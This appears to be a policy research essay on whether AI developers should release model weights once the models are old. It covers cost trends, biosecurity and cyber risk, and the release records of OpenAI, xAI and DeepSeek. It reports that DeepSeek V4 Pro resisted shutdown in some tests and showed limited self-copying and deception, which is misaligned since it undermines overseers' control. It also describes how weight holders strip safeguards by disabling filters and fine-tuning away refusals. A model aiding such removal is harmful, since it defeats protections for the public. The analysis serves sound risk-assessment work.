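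Distillation complicates the meaning of *g*, because an estimate of the computing used to train a student model usually leaves out the computing used to train its teacher. A commenter on the MIRI post suggested that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b might be distilled from a larger one, in which case nobody without the larger model could have trained it with so little computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues left models they knew to be distilled out of their main estimate because they wanted to isolate the effect of the final training run. The MIRI post includes them on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

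For a provider deciding when to release weights, MIRI's choice is right as long as followers can use the leader's model, but they may lose that access. The post notes a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude, and developers' new defences against distillation are one reason for the late-2026 forecasts that Chinese models may fall further behind. If a provider expects *g* = 16 and the real value turns out to be 3, then after two years an equal model costs $11 million rather than $390,000, and the weights are worth 28 times as much as the provider assumed.

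It is hard to say how far *g* would fall if leaders closed off access completely. The gap between 6 and 16 does not measure the effect of distillation, because the two estimates also differ in method. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tried something close to MIRI's approach in an appendix, they found factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and considered the method unreliable. MIRI's author adds that their results were similar with or without distilled models. That may mean distillation matters less than the developers fear, or that nobody outside the companies knows which models are distilled.

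Anyone who holds released weights can also use the model to train others, generating as many answers as their chips allow and seeing every probability it assigns. An old model is less useful for this than the newest hosted model, so this matters little while the newer one is available. It would matter much more to a state that had lost access to everything newer.

### GPT-2 over seven years

OpenAI's GPT-2 is old enough to provide a long record of what it costs to reproduce one model. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has twice trained models to match its largest version, which has about 1.5 billion weights. He estimated that training the original cost about $43,000, based on 32 Google chips running for a week at $8 an hour each.

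| Date | What the run needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 7 days | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips for about 3 hours | about $73 |

The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The yearly factor was 2.2 between 2019 and 2024 and about 4 between 2024 and 2026. Karpathy credited the earlier fall to better chips, software and training data. The table gives prices in dollars, so the 2.5 reflects cheaper computing as well as better methods, but it is still below the factor of 3 a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for methods alone.

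There are reasons to expect costs to fall faster for bigger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gains from new methods depend on the scale of the training run, and that for very small runs they may have been smaller than the gains from hardware. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so improvements that help mainly at large scale would barely have lowered its cost. Also, few people were trying to make it cheaper between 2019 and 2024, whereas dozens of companies compete to match each new frontier model.

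Even if the cost falls only 2.5-fold a year, a $100 million model would cost $16 million to match after two years and about $160,000 after seven. But a provider that relies on a delay of one or two years needs costs to fall faster, at something closer to MIRI's rates.

### Buying the answers

A state that only wants a model's output can pay a company that hosts one. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measures the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of them correctly at about $0.30 a question.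 Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well at $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold.

That example, at about 90-fold a year, is far from typical. The decline has also slowed, which the average doesn't show. According to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the price initially fell by 66% a quarter but by only 32% a quarter after two years. The yearly rate of decline therefore dropped from about 75-fold to less than 5-fold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part of its five-year trend.

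Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find slower declines in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time, which accounts for reasoning models that have a low price per token but use enough tokens to cost more per question. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models, and roughly half as fast when all models were included. It fell fastest for strong models. On GPQA Diamond, it fell about 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group.

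Some of that fall reflects sellers cutting their profit margins to compete. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of running them. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed the remaining fall, a factor of about 3 a year, to better methods. This is the third figure in the blog post's comparison, and it covers the cost of answering questions, not of training.

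Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds the slowest decline of all. His index of API list prices, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40% a year (a factor of less than 2) from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline after January 2026. The plausible range is wide, partly because removing a few suspect benchmarks makes the decline slower. He also tried to measure the price per completed task, but his data could not establish whether it had risen or fallen, and he withdrew the result reported in an earlier version.

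Zhu and Roodman can both be right, because Zhu measures the whole market and Roodman measures only its cheapest models. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's record low prices. A government trying to replace a particular model would look for the cheapest equivalent, so Roodman's figures are the better guide to what it would pay. Zhu's figures suggest that a buyer who sticks with familiar models may see little of the saving.

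Zhu also found that the price of any one model hardly changes after its release, falling by about 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement comes from new models that do more for a similar price, and a state that holds only old weights misses those gains. If it had received o3 in January 2025, its cost per question would have fallen since then only as far as better chips and software for running the model allowed, while other buyers moved to Luna. Part of the 30 cents was OpenAI's margin, but a margin cannot explain a gap of several hundredfold. The state could still prefer o3 because nobody can switch it off, but it would pay much more per question.

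Newer weights would not necessarily be cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model of the day rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and use more tokens on each problem.

### Running it at home

The remaining cost is hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The main limit is memory, because the card has to hold the weights while the model runs. Engineers can store each weight in half a byte with some loss of accuracy, so a model with 30 billion weights, such as the newer Qwen, needs about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card.

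Developers have made small models more capable partly by spending more on training them. Epoch AI reports that training data per active weight in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models have used about 20 times more data per weight than a 2022 scaling law recommended as the best use of a training budget. That law minimised only the cost of training, but a developer that expects millions of people to run a model will spend more on training to make each answer cheaper.

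Within about a year of a frontier model's release, an individual could run a newer, smaller model on a desktop computer and get roughly the same benchmark performance. The frontier model itself would stay the same size, so a state that received its weights after a year would still need the chips the model required at release.

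## What can old weights still do after better models exist?

Cheaper substitutes reduce the advantage that old weights offer, but the weights remain just as dangerous. A model that can break into a hospital's network in 2026 can still do so in 2028 unless someone has secured the network.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. With a frontier target, a government wants to know who is building the most powerful systems, so it watches the largest training runs and can ignore older models. With a fixed-capability target, it worries about one ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and has to track every model with that ability. That set only grows, because new models join it and released ones never leave. A provider has a frontier target if it fears losing its lead and a fixed-capability target if it fears a man-made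 epidemic.

A rough formula shows what the second fear depends on. The harm to expect each year from a set of weights is

*harm = N × p × H*

Here *N* is the number of people who try to do damage with the model's help, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average damage when one does. Newer models affect the harm from old weights only indirectly, if attackers switch to them or defenders use them. Otherwise that harm falls only if something else lowers one of the three numbers, and several developments are likely to raise them.

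### How old weights can become more dangerous

Developers test a model before release with the techniques available at the time, but later techniques can give it new abilities. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before OpenAI showed the first model that reasons at length before answering. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a set of about 1,000 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and showed that further training on just these examples could turn an ordinary model into a reasoning one. Anyone with Llama's weights could then have given it this ability very cheaply and without Meta's help.

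Few people had a reason to give the old Llama reasoning training, because DeepSeek's R1 was already available and much cheaper to run. Judging by what the same training did for other models, Llama might well have become the strongest open reasoning model if R1 had not existed. So a test on release day can only give a minimum for what the weights will eventually be able to do.

One response is to judge a model by features that cannot change after its release, such as how much computing its developer used to train it or how well it predicts text. Both are hard to write into a rule. Legislators are unlikely to care about text prediction, and a limit on computing would come too late for the large models that people have already downloaded. A fixed limit would also allow more capable models each year, because developers need less and less computing to reach a given ability.

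Delaying a release helps more than the argument from ageing implies, because a provider that waits two years can apply two years of new techniques to the old model before deciding whether to release it. With such a delay, Llama's provider would have discovered the model's reasoning ability well before release. The provider still wouldn't learn what the model could do with techniques invented after its release.

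Better tools can have a similar effect without any further training. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how general-purpose AI agents can now operate some specialised biology models on their own. This lets a wider range of people use models that once needed an expert, and lets experts try out many more designs. The danger of an old model therefore depends partly on the newer models that other companies release.

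Existing models also seem to have a good deal of unused ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A better interface or more practice could close some of that gap without changing the weights.

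Cheaper hardware raises *N*. Downloadable models can outlast both the developer's support and its control, and as they become cheaper to run and adapt, some may come within reach of people who could not have used them at release. In a forum post, Frettoli imagines states that are "compute-poor but model-rich", with few chips but a large stock of old models. The post offers no measurements, and the effect is limited because someone with a single graphics card would rather run a newer, smaller model of similar ability. Cheaper hardware therefore makes the old weights themselves more dangerous only in skills where the small models have not caught up.

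A holder can also remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a filter that checks requests or answers is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can switch it off. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but further training removes them, and users have already shared thousands of text models altered to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Legal terms don't offer much protection either. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models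 anyway.

A more durable method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot easily extract what a model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. They also cite a filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But when OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, they found it ineffective. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

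A provider that plans to release weights late has to filter the data before training, perhaps two years before the release, and the filtered model would be worse at biology while customers are paying for it. The provider could train a second, filtered version for the locked copy, but it would have to pay for much of the training twice.

### What AI help did for novices in a laboratory

The best evidence of what old weights have actually done for people in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the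 internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial is unusually relevant to old weights because the companies' safety filters were off, which gave participants roughly the access that someone with the weights would have, and because the models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from spring 2025. A provider that waited 18 months before releasing weights would release models of this generation in late 2026.

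The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). On nearly every intermediate step, more participants succeeded with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and lower success with AI.

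The trial cannot rule out a meaningful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It tested only novices, and a trained biologist would notice more of a model's mistakes and ask it better questions.

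How the models will age depends partly on why they helped so little. If novices failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, a better model would not help them much either. However, SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to *Our Picks*, Homeland Security Newswire's digest of biosecurity research. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

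This is reassuring about old weights in one respect, because a model that gave wrong advice in 2025 will give the same wrong advice in 2027, even if newer models do not. But someone with the weights can correct the mistake with further training, or have a newer system check the model's answers. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer such errors. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what models can do with better tools.

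Olvera argues more generally in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with one or two steps of a biological attack changes the chance of success little, because many steps must all succeed. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give a 0.8% chance overall. Even if a model made one step certain, the overall chance would only rise to 1.6%.

The same multiplication has the opposite effect if a model helps a little with every step. Multiplying the chance of success at each step by 1.42, the trial's central estimate, raises it from 50% to 71% and raises the chance of completing every step from 0.8% to 9%, more than a tenfold increase. Real steps are not independent, novices would start well below 50% on most of them, and the 1.42 figure is very uncertain. Still, a modest benefit per task could produce a large one overall, and the trial was too small to tell whether it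 does.

More trials would help, but they are slow. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months and letting companies release models in between, because they can tighten a hosted model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. As the post acknowledges, this does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. For those, the trial has to come first. Delaying release by a year or two would leave time for a trial, which would cost a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions spent developing a leading model.

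### When an equal model is already public

Even if old weights remain dangerous, their marginal risk may be small. In the terms of the earlier formula, it is

*marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × H*

where the numbers marked 1 describe the world after the release and those marked 0 the world without it. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, the two products are almost the same. In cyber, this is often the situation. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that a researcher has used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 to discover previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. A provider that now released an older closed model of similar skill would not be giving hackers much that they lack.

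Releasing a model's weights adds little dangerous ability only if an open model already matches it in the dangerous skill, and a general index can hide a difference. In August 2026 Epoch AI found that no open model yet had the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which were far above the earlier trend. Releasing either then would have added a great deal to the cyber abilities openly available, even though open models trailed by only a few months in general ability. A provider could hardly make the comparison in biology, because nobody has published a good measurement of how far open models are behind.

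If developers of open models start removing dangerous biology from their training data and the method works, a new open model might beat an old closed one on every general test but know much less about pathogens. The old weights would then be the most hazardous ones available if released, and a rule that allowed release once a model has been overtaken would permit it.

Relying on marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. After that, every other developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk. Ten releases that each raise the expected harm by 5% raise it by 63% together, though each looks unimportant on its own. Because nobody can withdraw the released weights, the increase is permanent.

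The reply is still a good one for a single provider deciding about a single old model. Withholding the weights protects no one if an equivalent model is free to download. The provider has to check that the two models are equivalent in the skills that matter, with the safeguards removed from both.

### What a delay gives defenders time to do

Toner recommends preparing for the spread of fixed capabilities because she thinks preventing it indefinitely would be invasive and futile. She calls the time between a frontier model showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Companies and governments can lengthen it by slowing the spread or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly urges governments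 to reduce the expected damage at a given level of spread as well as trying to limit the spread.

Defenders have until the provider releases its weights or an equally capable open model appears, whichever comes first. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber, so a provider that waits two years still gives defenders only four to seven months before the capability is public. Its own release then does little extra damage, because the capability has already spread. A release is dangerous when it comes before an equally capable open model exists and before the defences are ready.

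Cyber defenders can fix many vulnerabilities within a few months of gaining access to a stronger model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs. After Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview, its next evaluation led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If those organisations fixed the vulnerabilities they published, many of those that an equally strong open model could have found no longer exist.

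A security fix protects only the machines that install it. Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices registered with it, according to The Decoder, and many devices don't use such a service. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps the details of bugs private for several months after fixing them, to protect people who are slow to update. That caution has become more important because a published fix shows where the flaw was, and open-weight models can use it to build an attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

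In cyber, the harm from old weights probably does fall with time, but unevenly. A company that updates its software every week faces little risk from a two-year-old model if defenders have already found and fixed the flaws it is likely to find. A factory or hospital with equipment that nobody updates remains as exposed as it was when the model was new. The buffer also has to be long enough for defenders to make repairs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. That is enough time for most automatically updated machines to install an existing repair, but hardly enough for a software company to find and repair hundreds of flaws. Companies also get some buffer from the open-weight lag, but that lag is shrinking, and The Decoder reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to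 prepare.

Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches most people within a week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers biological weapons the greatest concern, partly because they are so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Toner, who says she is no expert in biosecurity, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens at once. Governments could do some of this during a two-year release delay. The vaccines would take much longer, as researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

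Governments have not moved quickly so far. Toner thought the buffer for models able to help novices create known pathogens had already begun, citing a document OpenAI published in February 2025. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, and *Science* reported tempered praise from biosecurity experts. Britain founded an AI Biosecurity Lab at about the same time, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These steps are sensible, but they came more than a year and a half after the warning, while open models were catching up with closed ones, and the lab has barely started work.

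Some of the slow defences, once they exist, work against old and new models alike. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whichever model gave the advice, whereas a repair to a browser removes only one flaw. If suppliers everywhere screened their orders reliably, *p* would fall for all models, and a provider would have a much better case for releasing old weights. A fixed delay doesn't ensure that this screening will be in place, so it would be safer to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge only once it is.

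### When defenders have the stronger model

If the frontier keeps moving, defenders can use newer models than the ones attackers download. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes this argument about AI systems that turn against people, rather than about human criminals. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open one. If the closed models are trustworthy and an open one turns out not to be, he reasons, the closed models have six months to warn people and plan a response, and defenders should still have the advantage after that.

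The same reasoning works quite well for hacking, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws and the stronger model should find most of them first. Mozilla's experience fits this, but Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, and most owners of vulnerable computers did not. When only a handful of companies and their partners have the stronger model, it protects everyone else only through the fixes that reach them.

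A stronger model helps defenders less in biology. Toner thinks a newer model could, to some extent and in some cases, develop vaccines against viruses that an older one helped make. A better model might well speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions while the disease was spreading. An attacker needs only one success, and the defender's advantage in knowledge is useful only after all of that work.

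Alexander treats human misuse separately, and his argument relies on a small attack serving as a warning. He points out that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. A small AI-assisted attack would then alarm governments into banning open weights long before a large one became possible. He expects something similar for hacking, with some billions of dollars in damage before the government acts. But he concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempt in the period when AI can help with small attacks but not large ones.

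A bigger problem for permanent release is that a ban after the first attack would stop new models from coming out but could not recall the ones already on people's disks. The case of Llama suggests that the model behind the small attack might not have reached its full ability, so the government might not have seen even roughly the worst it could do. Somebody could later get more out of the same weights with training and tools that did not exist when the ban was passed.

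## Which developers release older models, or only models that others have overtaken?

A few developers have delayed releasing a model's weights, or promised to release them once a better model existed. Their record shows how hard it is to delay a release and how reliable such promises are.

### GPT-2, released over nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage in a similar style. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release. It published a weaker version first so that it could look for problems before publishing a stronger one.

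OpenAI used the interval fairly well. In May it also published a collection of text written by all four versions, so that researchers could train people and software to recognise it. By November it had a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's output, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Cornell researchers asked readers to rate the text's credibility. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little danger.

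But OpenAI did not fully control the timetable. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. For the last three months before OpenAI released its version, people could already get a similar model.

OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 while the model was still new, so we can learn little from the case about releasing old weights. It does show that a developer can keep to a cautious schedule it has chosen, and that outsiders can shorten the time during which a delay is useful.

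### xAI's promise to open each Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to a general policy of releasing old models. In March 2024 it published the 314 billion weights of Grok-1 under a licence that allows almost any use. xAI reported that the model scored 73% on a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above GPT-3.5 and well below GPT-4. Grok-1 was still the company's current model at the time, although xAI announced its successor 11 days later.

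When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would open each version once the next was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be stable within a few months, when xAI would open Grok 2. xAI published Grok 2's weights on 23 August 2025, about a year after the model's launch. By then Grok 3 had been out for six months and Grok 4 for six weeks.

Grok 2 ranked among the leading chatbots in the summer of 2024. By the time xAI released its weights a year later, anyone could download much stronger models, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Grok 2 also took up about 500 gigabytes and needed eight specialised chips to run, whereas gpt-oss-120b could run on one. The release therefore added very little risk, but most users had little use for it.

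Musk added that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which meant February 2026. It is not clear that xAI met that date. The main evidence that xAI keeps its promise is therefore Grok 2, which did come out, though later than "a few months" suggests. Technical difficulty does not explain the delay, since xAI only had to keep a file and upload it.

### Why other American laboratories keep retired models closed

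*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, notes that the leading laboratories do not openly release even their older models, and gives fear of distillation as one reason. xAI evidently shared this fear, because its licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model to train other AI models.

That fear is reasonable for a model a few months old, but much less so for one that an open model has already matched, since a rival could distil the open model instead. Releasing an old model could still reveal trade secrets, such as its size and design, if the developer builds its newer models in a similar way.

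OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4 suggests that a model's age alone does not persuade a company to release its weights. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and changing course was not the top priority. OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT three months later, about a year after open models had matched it. Altman said only that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day. That August, OpenAI instead published the weights of gpt-oss, which it had trained for open release.

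In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released, but it did not promise to publish them. The files will therefore still exist if a government ever wants to bargain for them. Currently, a company that publishes a retired model takes on a small risk and gains almost nothing.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, by contrast, built its reputation on publishing its best weights. On 3 December 2026 it set out the conditions under which it might stop. The news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes a 12-page summary of the company's policy on four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

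For each of these risks, DeepSeek compares a new model with two reference groups, the strongest open-weight models and the closed models at the frontier. The result puts the model into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis against the company's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
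| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the company cannot show a sufficient margin at L3, it will not publish the weights. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, DeepSeek could then postpone the release, substitute another version of the model or limit particular abilities.

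The comparison is separate for each risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model's general ranking does not determine its tier. A model rated L1 in three areas and L3 in biology would still need the L3 safety margin.

DeepSeek also decides separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer the model as a hosted service. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that approval for the website or the API does not authorise a download. DeepSeek could therefore host a model for months before publishing its weights, or never publish them.

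The approving body is a new ethics committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two deputies. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it may invite outside experts when necessary. The committee that can delay a model therefore includes people who build and sell it.

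### Testing a model as a downloader would run it

DeepSeek's evaluators assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. A downloaded model comes without the hosted service's filters, so DeepSeek tests candidates for open release with those filters switched off. 程 lists this testing as a condition for L2, while TechNode and 刘 report that it applies to every model the company plans to publish.

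Testing a model with its filters switched off is necessary but may not be enough, because the model still has its trained refusals, which a downloader can remove. Testing what a model tends to do has the same weakness. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that can but shows no inclination to. That distinction is meaningful for a model on DeepSeek's own servers, but anyone with the weights can change the inclination. Before a permanent release, a cautious evaluator would try to train the refusals away, then measure what the model can do.

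Most of the safeguards in the policy also stop working, or become easy to evade, once the weights are public. DeepSeek publishes a model card describing the model and its test results, forbids harmful uses in its licence, and watches for reports of problems after release. 程 also reports that DeepSeek screens its data sources and cleans the text before training, which has a more lasting effect, and that at L2 it prioritises measures that still work after release.

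### What it means to be overtaken

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model's tier can change while its weights stay the same. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in January that is better at hacking than any open model, though worse than the best closed ones. The model is L2 for cyber and needs the committee's approval. In March, Moonshot publishes an open model that is better at hacking. If DeepSeek then reassesses its own model, the model drops to L1 and no longer needs that approval.

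The same logic applies to the two kinds of ageing that a provider of locked weights would rely on. A leading closed model starts at L3. It falls to L2 once a better closed model replaces it at the frontier, which has recently taken less than two months, and to L1 only after someone publishes a stronger open model. In cyber, judging by AISI's estimates, that takes at least four to seven months. Most of the wait is therefore between L2 and L1, and a provider that applied DeepSeek's rule would wait longest in the areas where open models are furthest behind.

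DeepSeek's models will probably fall into the strictest tier, L3, only occasionally. In AISI's cyber tests, leading Chinese open models trailed the closed frontier, which would have placed them at L2 or below. L3 will matter if DeepSeek catches up, either overall or in one skill. The tier could be hard to judge for a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which seems to be much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Whether such a model was L3 or L2 in cyber would depend on how much weight an evaluator gave to each test.

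At L3 DeepSeek has to consider absolute hazard, because the margin is measured from a fixed red line, but at L1 it relies mostly on marginal risk. A model can pass at L1 because a more dangerous one is already public, so one careless release by a competitor loosens the conditions for DeepSeek. According to 程, the company plans to estimate each harm's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which is sensible because many small increases can add up. But no committee has to approve an L1 release, however large the total has become.

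If other companies deliberately weaken their models' hacking skills, those models would not raise the open-weight reference for cyber, so a DeepSeek model with full hacking skills could remain at L2 for longer. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Whether voluntary promises hold

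DeepSeek made its first public safety promises in December 2024, two years before this policy, when it and sixteen other Chinese companies committed to search their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do (Singer 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such risks (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*). The newspaper added that Chinese companies did not announce the results of these tests. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese companies.

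Practice improved late in 2026, when DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that the model showed limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but resisted being shut down in some tests. Concordia AI warned that the model's improved safety depended on built-in safeguards that a skilled user could bypass. Publishing that finding counts in DeepSeek's favour, though the model's weights were already public.

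No hard case has yet tested DeepSeek's new policy, and the company has not withheld any model under it. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. At L2 and L3, DeepSeek's own judgement is decisive, because its red lines rest mainly on expert opinion and it documents the safety margin internally.

Commercial interest could also lead DeepSeek to withhold too much. Inc. Russia points out that if the company kept its strongest models closed, business customers would depend more on its cloud service. DeepSeek could then cite safety for a decision that also suited its finances, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason had driven it. A safety exception judged only by the provider is therefore a serious weakness for a state waiting for promised weights.

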